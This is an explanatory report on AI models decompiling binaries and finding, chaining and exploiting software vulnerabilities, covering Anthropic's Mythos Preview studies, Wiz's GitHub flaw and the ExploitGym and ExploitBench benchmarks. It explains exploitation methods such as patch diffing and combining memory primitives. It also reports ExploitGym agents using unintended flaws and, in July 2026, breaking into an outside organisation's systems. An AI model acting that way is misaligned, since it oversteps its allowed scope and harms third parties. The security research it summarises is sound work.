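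These figures come mainly from small, specialised models, and stronger models probably do better. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on functions from real software, using a tool of the same name that tries to prove that a recovered function is equivalent to the conventional decompiler's output. When GPT-5.5 was given one function at a time, the tool proved its code equivalent for 78.6% of unoptimised functions and 74.1% of optimised ones. However, the tool can prove only about half of the pairs that are known to be equivalent, and most of the rejected functions that Dramko and colleagues examined were correct. GPT-5.5's true error rate is therefore uncertain, but probably well below a quarter.

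### Flaws that vanish and flaws that appear

For security work, it matters most whether the original's flaws survive in the recovered code. Liu, Raff and Micinski collected 287 functions with publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 94 open-source projects, along with inputs that made the original functions crash. They then checked whether the recovered versions crashed on the same inputs.

LLM4Decompile produced 183 versions that compiled, and 25 of them no longer crashed. That is about 14% of the functions that compiled and 8.7% of all the functions. GLM-5.2, working directly from assembly, produced 66 functions that compiled, and 11 of them no longer crashed. The crash also disappeared in three functions from Hex-Rays and none from Ghidra, although their output compiled much less often.

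A flaw can disappear because the model has changed a constant, chosen a wider type for a number, or added a check. Suppose that a program copies `n` bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking whether they fit. Programmers normally include such a check, so a model might supply it:

```c
if (n <= 64)                    // absent from the binary
    memcpy(buffer, name, n);    // copies n bytes into the buffer
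```

A long name overwrites the memory next to the buffer in the original program, but not in the recovered code. Someone reading the recovered code would conclude that this part of the program was safe, and a fuzzer running it would find no crash. But the experiment tested the code only by running it, so it doesn't show how often a human analyst or another model would miss the flaw when reading it.

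Recovered code can also contain flaws that the original lacks. About 5% of the GitHub functions recovered by LLM4Decompile crashed on inputs that the original handled correctly. Hu and colleagues give an example in which decompilation introduced a common kind of vulnerability. The original function correctly checks that a request stays inside a buffer. The recovered version adds the request's starting point to its length and compares the total with the buffer's size, which works until the total is too large for a 32-bit number. A starting point of 4,294,967,280 and a length of 16 add up to 2³², which a 32-bit number stores as 0, so the recovered version accepts a request far outside the buffer.

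Strong models make this kind of mistake too. In one case Dramko and colleagues describe, the original code looks up a table entry by calling another function, which performs additional checks. GPT-5.5 replaced the call with direct access to the table. The result was shorter and easier to read, but it made the program appear to skip those checks. Faultless flagged the missing call, and the model restored it.

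### What checking costs

An analyst or an agent can use recovered code to find suspicious places and then confirm each one in the binary, so neither has to trust the recovered code. Anthropic, for example, gives its model both the recovered code and the binary. Checking the binary is a good way to catch flaws that exist only in the recovered code. If an input that should cause a crash has no effect on the real program, the analyst can usually discard that finding.

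Checking only the reported flaws will make a list of findings more accurate, but it misses flaws that have vanished from the recovered code, because they produce no finding to check. To catch them, someone has to compare all of the relevant recovered code with the binary, or search the binary or its pseudo-C separately.

Checking even a single finding can take work, because the analyst has to run the program and find an input that reaches the suspect function through the rest of the code. Running the program may be difficult if it was built for an unusual device.

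Comparing whole functions automatically is practical but often inconclusive. Hu and colleagues allowed 60 seconds to explore each of the two binaries. At that rate, 1,000 functions would take about 33 hours in sequence, or less in parallel. But the final code passed its tests and completed the comparison with no difference found in only 56.5% of their 960 tasks. In about 40%, the code passed the tests but the comparison timed out, covered only part of the possible behaviour or failed for another reason. The method also needs the function's correct calling interface, which stripping can hide.

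Faultless is much faster, reaching a verdict in under a second for 90.1% of functions, and it can examine a function without compiling or running it. However, it uses the conventional decompiler's pseudo-C as its standard, so it can miss a mistake there if the model repeats it.

When Dramko and colleagues gave the tool's feedback back to GPT-5.5, the share of functions proved equivalent rose from 73.5% to 92.1% on unoptimised code. Part of the improvement came from the model undoing its own rewriting. It changed readable expressions such as `root->left` back to `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, and some of its final versions were almost identical to the pseudo-C. These changes made the code more faithful but less readable, and readability was the reason for using a model.

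There is some evidence on how much time language models save analysts. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 expert and 24 novice analysts studying two small programs. Each analyst had help from a language model on one of the programs. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised functions, suggested names and looked for vulnerabilities, while the analysts could still see the pseudo-C. With this help, novices understood the program about 98% faster, roughly matching the experts. The experts' speed did not change significantly.

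Three analysts reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a buffer) that did not exist, each after the model had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. The study did not let participants run the programs, which would have been the most direct way to disprove the suggestion. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and the models are now old. Overall, misunderstandings were no more common with a model than without one, appearing in ten written solutions in each group.

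Newer models can do the whole analysis of programs this small. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same two programs and access to the reverse-engineering tool IDA Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the best human analysts. The scoring gave points for correct observations but did not penalize invented flaws, so the result doesn't show whether these models avoid false alarms.

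The study also suggests that the leading commercial models may not need cleaned-up code to search for flaws. They did not do measurably better when Doria and colleagues replaced the decompiled code with the original source, although with only five runs per model on each program, the study could have missed a modest benefit. If these models can work equally well from pseudo-C, using it directly would avoid the errors that rewriting introduces. People would still benefit from the more readable code.

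That approach becomes harder as programs grow. The two test programs had 26 functions each, and the strongest agents read widely and seldom returned to code they had already seen. Doria and colleagues also tested whether code from 4,000 real binaries would fit in a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of one million tokens, which are short pieces of text. The decompiled code was too long for 1.9% to 39.1% of binaries, depending on the group. Assembly, which an agent might need to check the decompiler itself, takes up about twice as much space. In a large program, an agent therefore has to choose which parts to read and which to check.

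## Finding flaws in closed-source programs

Carlini and colleagues handled the size of real programs by running many agents, each starting from a different part of the code. They had developed this method on open-source software, and for closed-source programs they added a step at the start.

1. Mythos Preview reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary.
2. An agent receives both the reconstruction and the binary. Its instructions are to look for vulnerabilities and to check its conclusions against the binary where appropriate.
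3. The researchers repeat the search many times across the program. On open-source projects, the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the agents began with the highest-rated files.
4. On open-source projects, a final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

Carlini and colleagues say they ran the closed-source searches in the same way. They do not report how accurate the reconstructions were, how many runs they needed or how many of the reported flaws were false.

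Anthropic's researchers report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker crash servers remotely. Others were in phone firmware, the software built into the device, and let the researchers take full control of smartphones. On desktop operating systems, the model chained exploits to gain higher access privileges. The researchers worked offline and followed the rules of each maker's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. When Anthropic published these claims in April 2026, no maker had released a fix, so the company named no products and outsiders could not inspect any of the results.

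### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, the fingerprints mentioned earlier, for some of the withheld files. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the file from the number or make two files with the same number. A developer can therefore publish a hash to commit to a finding without revealing it.

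1. The developer writes a report or an exploit, computes its hash and publishes only the hash.
2. The developer sends the report privately to the software's maker, who prepares a fix.
3. The developer publishes the file. Anyone can compute its hash, and if this matches the published one, the same file must have existed when the hash first appeared.

The match has to be exact, so Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which explains the system the company now uses for open-source findings, specifies the format of each file, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them. Each file also contains a hash of the proof of concept, so the commitment covers that as well.

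A matching hash shows that the developer had the file and did not alter it later. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, or that a model found it without help. A developer could also publish many hashes and reveal the files behind only those that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this in its public ledger of open-source findings by keeping every hash on the list and marking those it withdraws, although a finding withdrawn before publication remains secret.

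A hash also can't prove that a finding existed before outsiders could see the hash. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when the company had revealed each finding. The hashes from April are easier to date because they appeared in a public post.

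That post lists two hashes for closed-source findings, one for a way past a smartphone's lock screen and one for a remote attack that crashes an operating system. Anthropic promised to reveal the finding behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. If it had reported both flaws by the day of the post, the deadline would have been 20 August 2026 at the latest. Anthropic had revealed neither finding as of July and does not appear to have done so since, so outsiders cannot yet use them to judge how well the method works.

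Even if Anthropic publishes the documents behind its hashes, they will support only part of its claims. Getting past a lock screen is different from taking full control of a phone. The post also gives no hash for the privilege escalation chains on closed-source desktop systems; its privilege escalation hashes are for Linux and FreeBSD, whose source code is public.

All 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported through its disclosure dashboard by 2 November 2026 were in open-source projects. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* extends the company's reporting rules to closed-source software, but only where Anthropic has permission to do the research.

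The one public record of related work on a commercial operating system is Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5*. It credits a kernel flaw, which an app could use to crash the computer, to the security company Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". This confirms that Claude helped find a real flaw in Apple's software, but Apple publishes the source code of much of its kernel, so the researchers may not have needed to work from a binary. Apple's notes don't connect the flaw to the hashes from April.

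### Turning patches into exploits

A later Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), describes its method in much more detail. It tested whether models could identify a flaw from the update that fixes it and then write an exploit for computers that had not yet installed the update. Security researchers call the first part patch diffing. They compare the program before and after the update, find what changed, and ask what the change was meant to prevent.

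Suppose that the comparison turns up this difference:

```c
// before the update
entry = table[index];

// after the update
if (index >= count)
    return ERROR;
entry = table[index];
```

The new check rejects any position past the end of the table, so the old version must have accepted such positions. An attacker now knows which function to study, what kind of flaw it contains and roughly what input would trigger it.

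Someone searching without an updated version to compare has none of this information. They have to choose among thousands of functions without knowing whether any contains a flaw, and if a long search finds nothing, the code may be safe or they may have missed something. The updated program also helps check a result, because an input that crashes the old version but not the new one has probably reached the flaw that the update repaired.

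Patch diffing still takes skill, because an update may change many functions for reasons unrelated to the fix, and the compiler may rearrange code that the programmers did not touch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities.

For the closed-source part of their study, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft disclosed in January and February 2026. All the tested models were trained on earlier data, so they could not have memorised the answers. The researchers chose flaws that allowed privilege escalation because a program can check whether an ordinary user account has gained the rights of SYSTEM, the account with full control of a Windows machine.

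The models received the old and new binaries, Microsoft's short public description of the flaw, and the function names, which Microsoft also publishes. They also received Ghidra's pseudo-C for the old version and a function-by-function list of differences between the two versions. The researchers prepared both in advance, using about two hours of computing for all the files. The models could compile code and run it as an ordinary user on a virtual machine with the vulnerable version of Windows.

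Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Before counting an attempt as a success, the researchers recompiled the submitted program and ran it on a fresh machine. A second AI agent checked the code and the attempt's record for cheating and confirmed that the attack used the intended flaw.

| Model | Flaws for which it caused a crash (of 21) | Flaws for which it gained full control (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
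| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

All four models could usually turn an update into a crash, but only Mythos Preview could turn the crash into full control. The list of differences helps most with causing the crash, because it shows where the flaw is, and much less with getting past the kernel's defences afterwards. In several attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 could read and write protected memory and found the kernel's location, but it could not combine these into a working exploit.

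Producing the crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage, and producing the eight exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

Reports disagree about how long the exploits took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives about 5.7 hours for the longest, whereas SecurityWeek reports that the model produced all eight within 18 hours. The Axios figure probably refers to the slowest crash, since Xiao and colleagues write that the first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours. The exploits also probably took longer than the crashes, as they did in the study's tests on the Firefox browser, where the model needed about three hours for all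 its crashes and 12 for all its exploits.

On either account, the model worked faster than most organisations install updates. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as an example of relatively fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker would still have to find vulnerable machines, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. Exploiting these Windows flaws also requires an existing account on the machine.

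Firefox is open-source, so the models could compare readable code, and their results suggest how much the missing source code mattered on Windows. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 14 of 18 Firefox flaws and built exploits for 8, which is close to its success rate on Windows. However, the Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, running on its own, and the models did not receive the official descriptions of the flaws. The results show that a strong model can often manage without source code, but the targets were too different to show that source code makes no difference.

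The study is good evidence that models can understand a flaw in a binary once they know where to look. It is weaker evidence for the method Anthropic described in April, because the binaries came with function names and the models worked from Ghidra's output without first rebuilding the source code. The test machine also crashed as soon as a program misused memory, which makes a flaw much easier to notice.

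### A flaw in GitHub

The best-documented case outside Anthropic is a flaw that the cloud security company Wiz found in GitHub, the largest service for storing and sharing source code. GitHub does not publish the source code of the services involved, but it sells a version called Enterprise Server that customers install on their own machines, so researchers can study its binaries.

When a user sends code to GitHub, the request passes through several internal services. According to Wiz's *Securing GitHub*, the first service copied some text supplied by the user into an internal message without removing the character that separates fields, so a user could add extra fields to the message. The next service trusted every field it received, including those that controlled security settings. Anyone with permission to send code to one project could run commands on GitHub's servers by changing several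 settings together.

The flaw was difficult to find because each service behaved reasonably if its assumptions about the others were correct, so someone had to follow the same piece of text through several compiled programs. Sagi Tzadik, one of the researchers, had suspected such a flaw for two years but thought the manual work would take too long. Wiz's *Hacking GitHub with a Semicolon & Claude with Sagi Tzadik* describes how he connected Claude to his reverse-engineering software and finished in 48 hours what Wiz estimates would have been months of analysis. Nobody did the work manually to test that estimate.

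Wiz confirmed the flaw on its own copy of Enterprise Server on 4 March 2026 and reported it to GitHub the same day. GitHub fixed its public website within six hours and released an update for Enterprise Server six days later. The flaw received a CVSS score of 8.7, near the top of the "high" range. On the public website, the researchers reached storage machines holding millions of other customers' projects, though they say they did not open any. When Wiz published its account on 28 April, it estimated that 88% of Enterprise Server installations were still vulnerable.

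This evidence is better verified than Anthropic's closed-source claims, because the maker confirmed the flaw, fixed it and paid one of the highest rewards in its bug bounty programme, and the technical details are public. The case shows what an expert can do with a model, but it is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone, since Tzadik chose the target and already had a lead. Alexis Wales, GitHub's chief information security officer, credited "skilled researchers who know how to ask the right questions". Wiz also describes only one success, so readers cannot calculate how often the approach works.

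### Searching for planted backdoors

A benchmark can show failures as well as successes. *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?*, by the software company Quesma, describes BinaryAudit, a test the company created with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that someone added on purpose, such as a secret password that always works. The testers gave AI agents binaries without source code, some of which had no backdoor, and asked them to find the backdoors.

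The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized binaries 49% of the time. Most models also often reported backdoors in clean binaries. Quesma was surprised that the agents could do the task at all but concluded that the approach was not ready for practical use.

False alarms matter so much here because backdoors are rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000 binaries, 10 of which contain a backdoor, and a model finds half of the backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of the clean files. It would report 5 real backdoors and 99 false ones, so about 95% of its reports would be wrong. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10 false reports for the 5 real ones.

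Backdoors are also harder to confirm than many accidental flaws. A program that writes outside its own memory will often crash, and an agent can show the flaw is real by causing the crash. A secret password causes no crash because the program is doing what its programmer intended, so someone has to decide whether the feature belongs there. The agent can test whether the password works, but only after finding it among the legitimate code.

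Claude Opus 4.6 is also much weaker than Mythos Preview at related tasks. When Carlini and colleagues asked both models to write exploits for flaws in an earlier version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. BinaryAudit's 49% is therefore probably too low for the strongest models of late 2026, though the need to control false alarms remains.

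### Why these results look stronger than the function scores

Some of these results may seem to conflict with the laboratory tests of source recovery. In the October 2026 comparison, a mid-sized model did poorly on Go functions. But one of the GitHub services that Wiz analysed was a compiled Go program, and the researchers still worked out how it handled the settings that mattered.

They only had to work out which settings the program read and what it did with them, which did not require code that would compile. They could check their conclusions by watching the messages on a running server. The models were also stronger than most of those in the function tests, and they could use professional reverse-engineering tools and choose what to examine next.

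Errors also matter less when finding flaws than when recovering a whole program, because an attacker needs only one correct finding and can discard the failures. Suppose that a model has a 99% chance of recovering any one function correctly. If errors are independent, its chance of recovering a 300-function program without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if an agent has only a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each attempt, its chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

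In Anthropic's searches, Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

A model may miss the same flaw every time, so real attempts are not fully independent. Xiao and colleagues tested this by giving three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview caused the right crash in all 50 attempts for 7 flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Repeated attempts therefore help most with flaws that a model finds only some of the time.

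More attempts also produce more false reports, so researchers using this strategy need an easy way to reject them. On open-source software, Carlini and colleagues could use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory as a program runs. Programmers normally add it when they compile the source code, which someone with only the binary cannot do. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues relied instead on the special settings of their test machine. Searching the software of a phone or an industrial device could be much harder if researchers cannot run many copies of it or see why it crashed.

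Part of the contrast comes from how researchers report their results. The function benchmarks count every failure, whereas Anthropic's April post and Wiz's account describe only successes. The June study is more informative because it reports the result for all 21 flaws, including the three that Mythos Preview could not trigger in any attempt.

### Obfuscated programs

Some software makers obfuscate their programs, which means that they deliberately make the code confusing without changing what it does. They may do this to hinder copying or cheating in games, and authors of malicious software do it to hinder analysts. For example, an obfuscation tool can replace `x + y` with the following expression:

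```c
(x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)
```

Here `^` marks the binary digits in which the two numbers differ, and `&` marks those that are 1 in both. For 5 and 3, these give 6 and 1, so 6 + 2 = 8, the same as ordinary addition. A tool can layer many such changes, add branches that never run, and keep text encrypted until the program uses it. Stronger tools translate parts of the program into instructions for an invented processor and include a simulator to run them. A decompiler then shows the simulator, while the program's real logic looks like meaningless data.

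The Windows results can't be extended to programs like these, because the Windows binaries came with their function names. Wiz does not mention any obfuscation in the GitHub services either.

Obfuscation could weaken patch diffing in particular. If the obfuscation tool makes new random choices each time the developer builds the program, a small repair can be lost among thousands of meaningless changes. Obfuscation also makes the code longer, so less of it fits in a model's context window. An agent that can run the program can get around some of this, because the program must eventually decrypt its text and perform its real calculations, and the agent can observe the results. Measuring how much that helps would require testing the same models on the same programs with and without obfuscation, and comparing the success rate and the cost.

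## Combining flaws on a single machine

Finding a flaw is usually only the first step in taking over a computer. The makers of operating systems and browsers assume that some flaws will remain, so they add protections that limit what an attacker can do with each one. To get past a protection, the attacker needs more information or access, which often has to come from another flaw.

### Why one flaw is rarely enough

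Modern systems, for example, use memory-address randomisation, which shifts code and data by a random distance each time the system starts. If code and data sat at the same addresses (numbered positions in memory) on every machine, an attacker could look them up on their own copy of the system.

Suppose an operating system always stores a setting that decides who has full control exactly 5,000 positions after a certain function. Today that function happens to be at address 812,000.

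| What the attacker's flaws allow | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing only | The attacker could change the setting but doesn't know where it is, and a wrong guess will probably crash the machine |
| Reading only | The attacker learns that the function is at 812,000 but can't change anything |
| Both | The attacker adds 5,000 to 812,000 and changes the setting at 817,000 |

Real chains can be longer. Linux places the memory it allocates while running separately from the kernel's code, so an attacker who has located the code may still need another way to find a particular record in that memory.

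An attacker who starts from a web page has several barriers to pass. In Chrome, for example, they would usually have to:

1. misuse memory inside V8, the engine that runs the page's JavaScript code;
2. get out of the area where V8 confines JavaScript objects, known as its heap sandbox, and run their own code in the browser tab;
3. escape the process sandbox, which gives the tab very few rights on the computer;
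4. use a flaw in the operating system to gain full control.

Where such protections are missing, a single serious flaw can be enough. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave full control to anyone who could reach the server over the network. FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's address, and the compiler had left its usual overflow check out of the affected function. The model only had to combine the flaw with apparently harmless information that anyone could get from the server, namely its identity and roughly when it had started. Carlini and colleagues report that no human took part after the initial request.

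An attacker can also build several primitives from one flaw. In one Linux case, a flaw let a program change individual bits of nearby memory. Mythos Preview arranged the memory so that one of those bits controlled a permission, and gained full control without a second flaw. The public benchmarks mostly measure this skill, which is different from noticing that two separate flaws can be combined.

### Joining known flaws

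Claims about chaining can refer to joining flaws that people have already found, finding new flaws and joining those, or completing a chain that someone else has outlined. Joining known flaws is the easiest ability to test, because researchers can give a model a fixed list of flaws and count its successes.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that it considered exploitable and tried to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded. The researchers do not say how many of the successes needed more than one flaw.

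In one chain described in detail, Mythos Preview combined two flaws. The first let an ordinary program read a single byte from memory that the kernel had already released, and the model developed this into a way to read kernel memory one byte at a time. A protection blocked reads from the areas attackers usually want, so the model found the addresses it needed in areas the protection did not cover. Because it still could not change anything, it added an unrelated flaw in the code that schedules network traffic, which let it make the kernel run a function of its choice. Together, the two flaws gave it full control. The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

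This is strong evidence that the model can combine known flaws, but the case is not typical. Carlini and colleagues chose it as one of the two best demonstrations, and both exploits need a permission that most hardened machines disable. Both flaws had also been public for more than a year.

The Firefox test mentioned earlier also began with known flaws, which Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and Mozilla had fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and Opus 4.6 produced two. These figures count successful attempts rather than distinct flaws. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers (the small stores that hold the values in use) but did not complete an exploit.

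Anthropic tested both models on a program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web content but lacks the process sandbox and the browser's other layers of defence, so each success is only one part of a browser attack. The comparison is still good evidence of a large improvement between the two models, because the experiment was the same for both.

### Finding new flaws and joining them

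A model that has to find the flaws itself must also recognise that a harmless-looking mistake could become useful in an attack. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is a clear example, although it only lets an attacker crash the machine.

When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere in the same code, a report that both removed the last item from a list and added a new one would crash the system. To do both, the start of the range had to be below one number and above a larger one, which would be impossible if OpenBSD compared the numbers correctly. But its comparison gave wrong answers when the numbers were extremely far apart, so an attacker could choose an unchecked start that passed both tests. Mythos Preview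 found both the missing check and the crash bug, and worked out that the first made the second reachable.

In each of the nearly dozen Linux cases mentioned earlier, the model found and combined two or three flaws, and sometimes four. In one case, it used one flaw to locate the kernel in memory, another to read an important record, and a third to write to memory that the kernel had released. It then filled memory with copies of a record so that one would be where the write landed. Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits for new flaws worked on fully protected systems, but they do not say how many attempts failed, and they withheld most of the details.

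Anthropic also reports exploits for every major web browser, including one that joined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It is less clear than for Linux how much the model did alone. For several browsers, it found the read and write primitives and combined them without help. The researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more severe. In one case, they added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation exploit, which let a web page write directly to the operating system's kernel. Carlini and colleagues do not say whether this was the four-flaw exploit or who suggested each addition. This shows that the model can help people complete a long chain, but not that it could have planned the chain itself.

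In a larger internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash each run produced on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and a handful at the next two, and gained full control of ten separate programs.

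Ten successes in 7,000 runs is about one in 700. The rate may be low partly because many entry points had no exploitable flaw. The programs were also fully up to date, so the model could not rely on a published exploit. But the test measured control of individual programs, not whole machines. Carlini and colleagues also do not say how many of the ten successes needed more than one flaw.

The researchers also report two failures. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not turn any into a working remote exploit, even after several thousand scans. They attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several customers share one computer while keeping them apart. A customer could easily use the flaw to crash the shared computer, but the model could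 not produce an exploit that took control of it.

### ExploitGym

Anthropic chose its own targets and examples, so benchmarks that others designed are a useful check. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

1. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the fix.
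2. It develops an exploit and tries it on a separate target containing a randomly generated secret. The agent can read the secret only by running code with rights it shouldn't have.
3. If the agent submits the correct secret, another AI agent reads the record of its work and decides whether it used the intended flaw.

The standard runs lasted up to two hours with several protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks that had been solved, this time with the protections on, including address randomisation and V8's heap sandbox. The table shows how many tasks the two best models solved in each condition.

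| Target | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections prevented 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and about 82% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, went from solving 54 tasks to solving 3. The other four models, which had each solved 4 to 15 tasks without the protections, solved none.

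One of GPT-5.4's exploits shows why protections matter so much. The supplied input crashed only a test version of V8, and the normal version returned a harmless error. GPT-5.4 found a variation that read past the end of an object in the normal version. It used this to find other addresses, then to read memory anywhere in the program, and then to run its own code. With the protections on, the exploit failed because GPT-5.4 could not find reliable addresses or leave V8's sandbox.

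Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself, under slightly different conditions. Wang and colleagues report that the model received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic's runs also relied on the Claude judge alone. When Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 exploits, the GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts every time, while the Claude judge twice accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw. The total of 157 may therefore be slightly too high.

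In other ways, the scores may understate the models' abilities. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 tasks within half an hour. Wang and colleagues also do not have a solution for every task, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

The rule about using the intended flaw excludes 69 further secrets that Mythos Preview obtained through other flaws, and another 90 that GPT-5.5 obtained that way. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few cases it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched for another. Some of these alternative flaws may already have been public, so the extra successes are only limited evidence that the models can find previously unknown ones. In July 2026, agents running ExploitGym broke into an outside organisation's systems,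 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses the incident.

### ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives no credit for an incomplete exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead measures how far models progress with 41 known V8 flaws. It divides the work into 16 capabilities, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The agent receives the source code, a short description and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. V8's sandbox and other normal protections are on.

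A program grades the submissions. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, it hides a random number there and checks whether the agent can report it. It repeats each test with a different memory layout and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. This prevents a model from succeeding with addresses copied from a published exploit, although it may still have memorized the general technique. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address, and none earned credit.

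Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and using a tool. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each model reached a given stage in at least one attempt.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Built a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
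| Built a primitive that works outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most models could trigger many of the flaws, but the sandbox stopped nearly all of them. Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 of 41 flaws when Lee and Brumley added a second series of runs, in which the system occasionally reminded the model to submit its work or keep going. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it used OpenAI's own coding software.

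Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench than on the V8 tasks in ExploitGym, where it solved only 17 of 185 with the protections on. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap. ExploitBench took its flaws from a public list of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes crashes found by automated testing, many of which may not help an attacker much. ExploitBench also supplies the fix and allows three attempts.

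In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. Lee says the model had no public description of the technique to copy, so this is good evidence that it can plan a difficult exploit without an outline from a person.

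Even a complete success in ExploitBench gives an attacker control of only one browser tab. The attacker would still have to get past the process sandbox and the operating system. Lee and Brumley also did not test whether the exploits would work on other versions of V8 or avoid detection.

### Scores in late 2026

By September 2026, newer models had scored higher than Mythos Preview on both benchmarks. The table gives the scores reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For the two Claude Fable models, OpenAI used the Mythos versions, which have fewer safeguards.

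| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

An ExploitGym score is the share of tasks solved, so 42.4% is about 381 of 898. The ExploitBench leaderboard uses the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, according to the research group Epoch AI. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16, or about 60%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, even though it had run its own code with fewer than half of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% therefore means that it completed all the exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% does not mean that it completed 78.5% of them.

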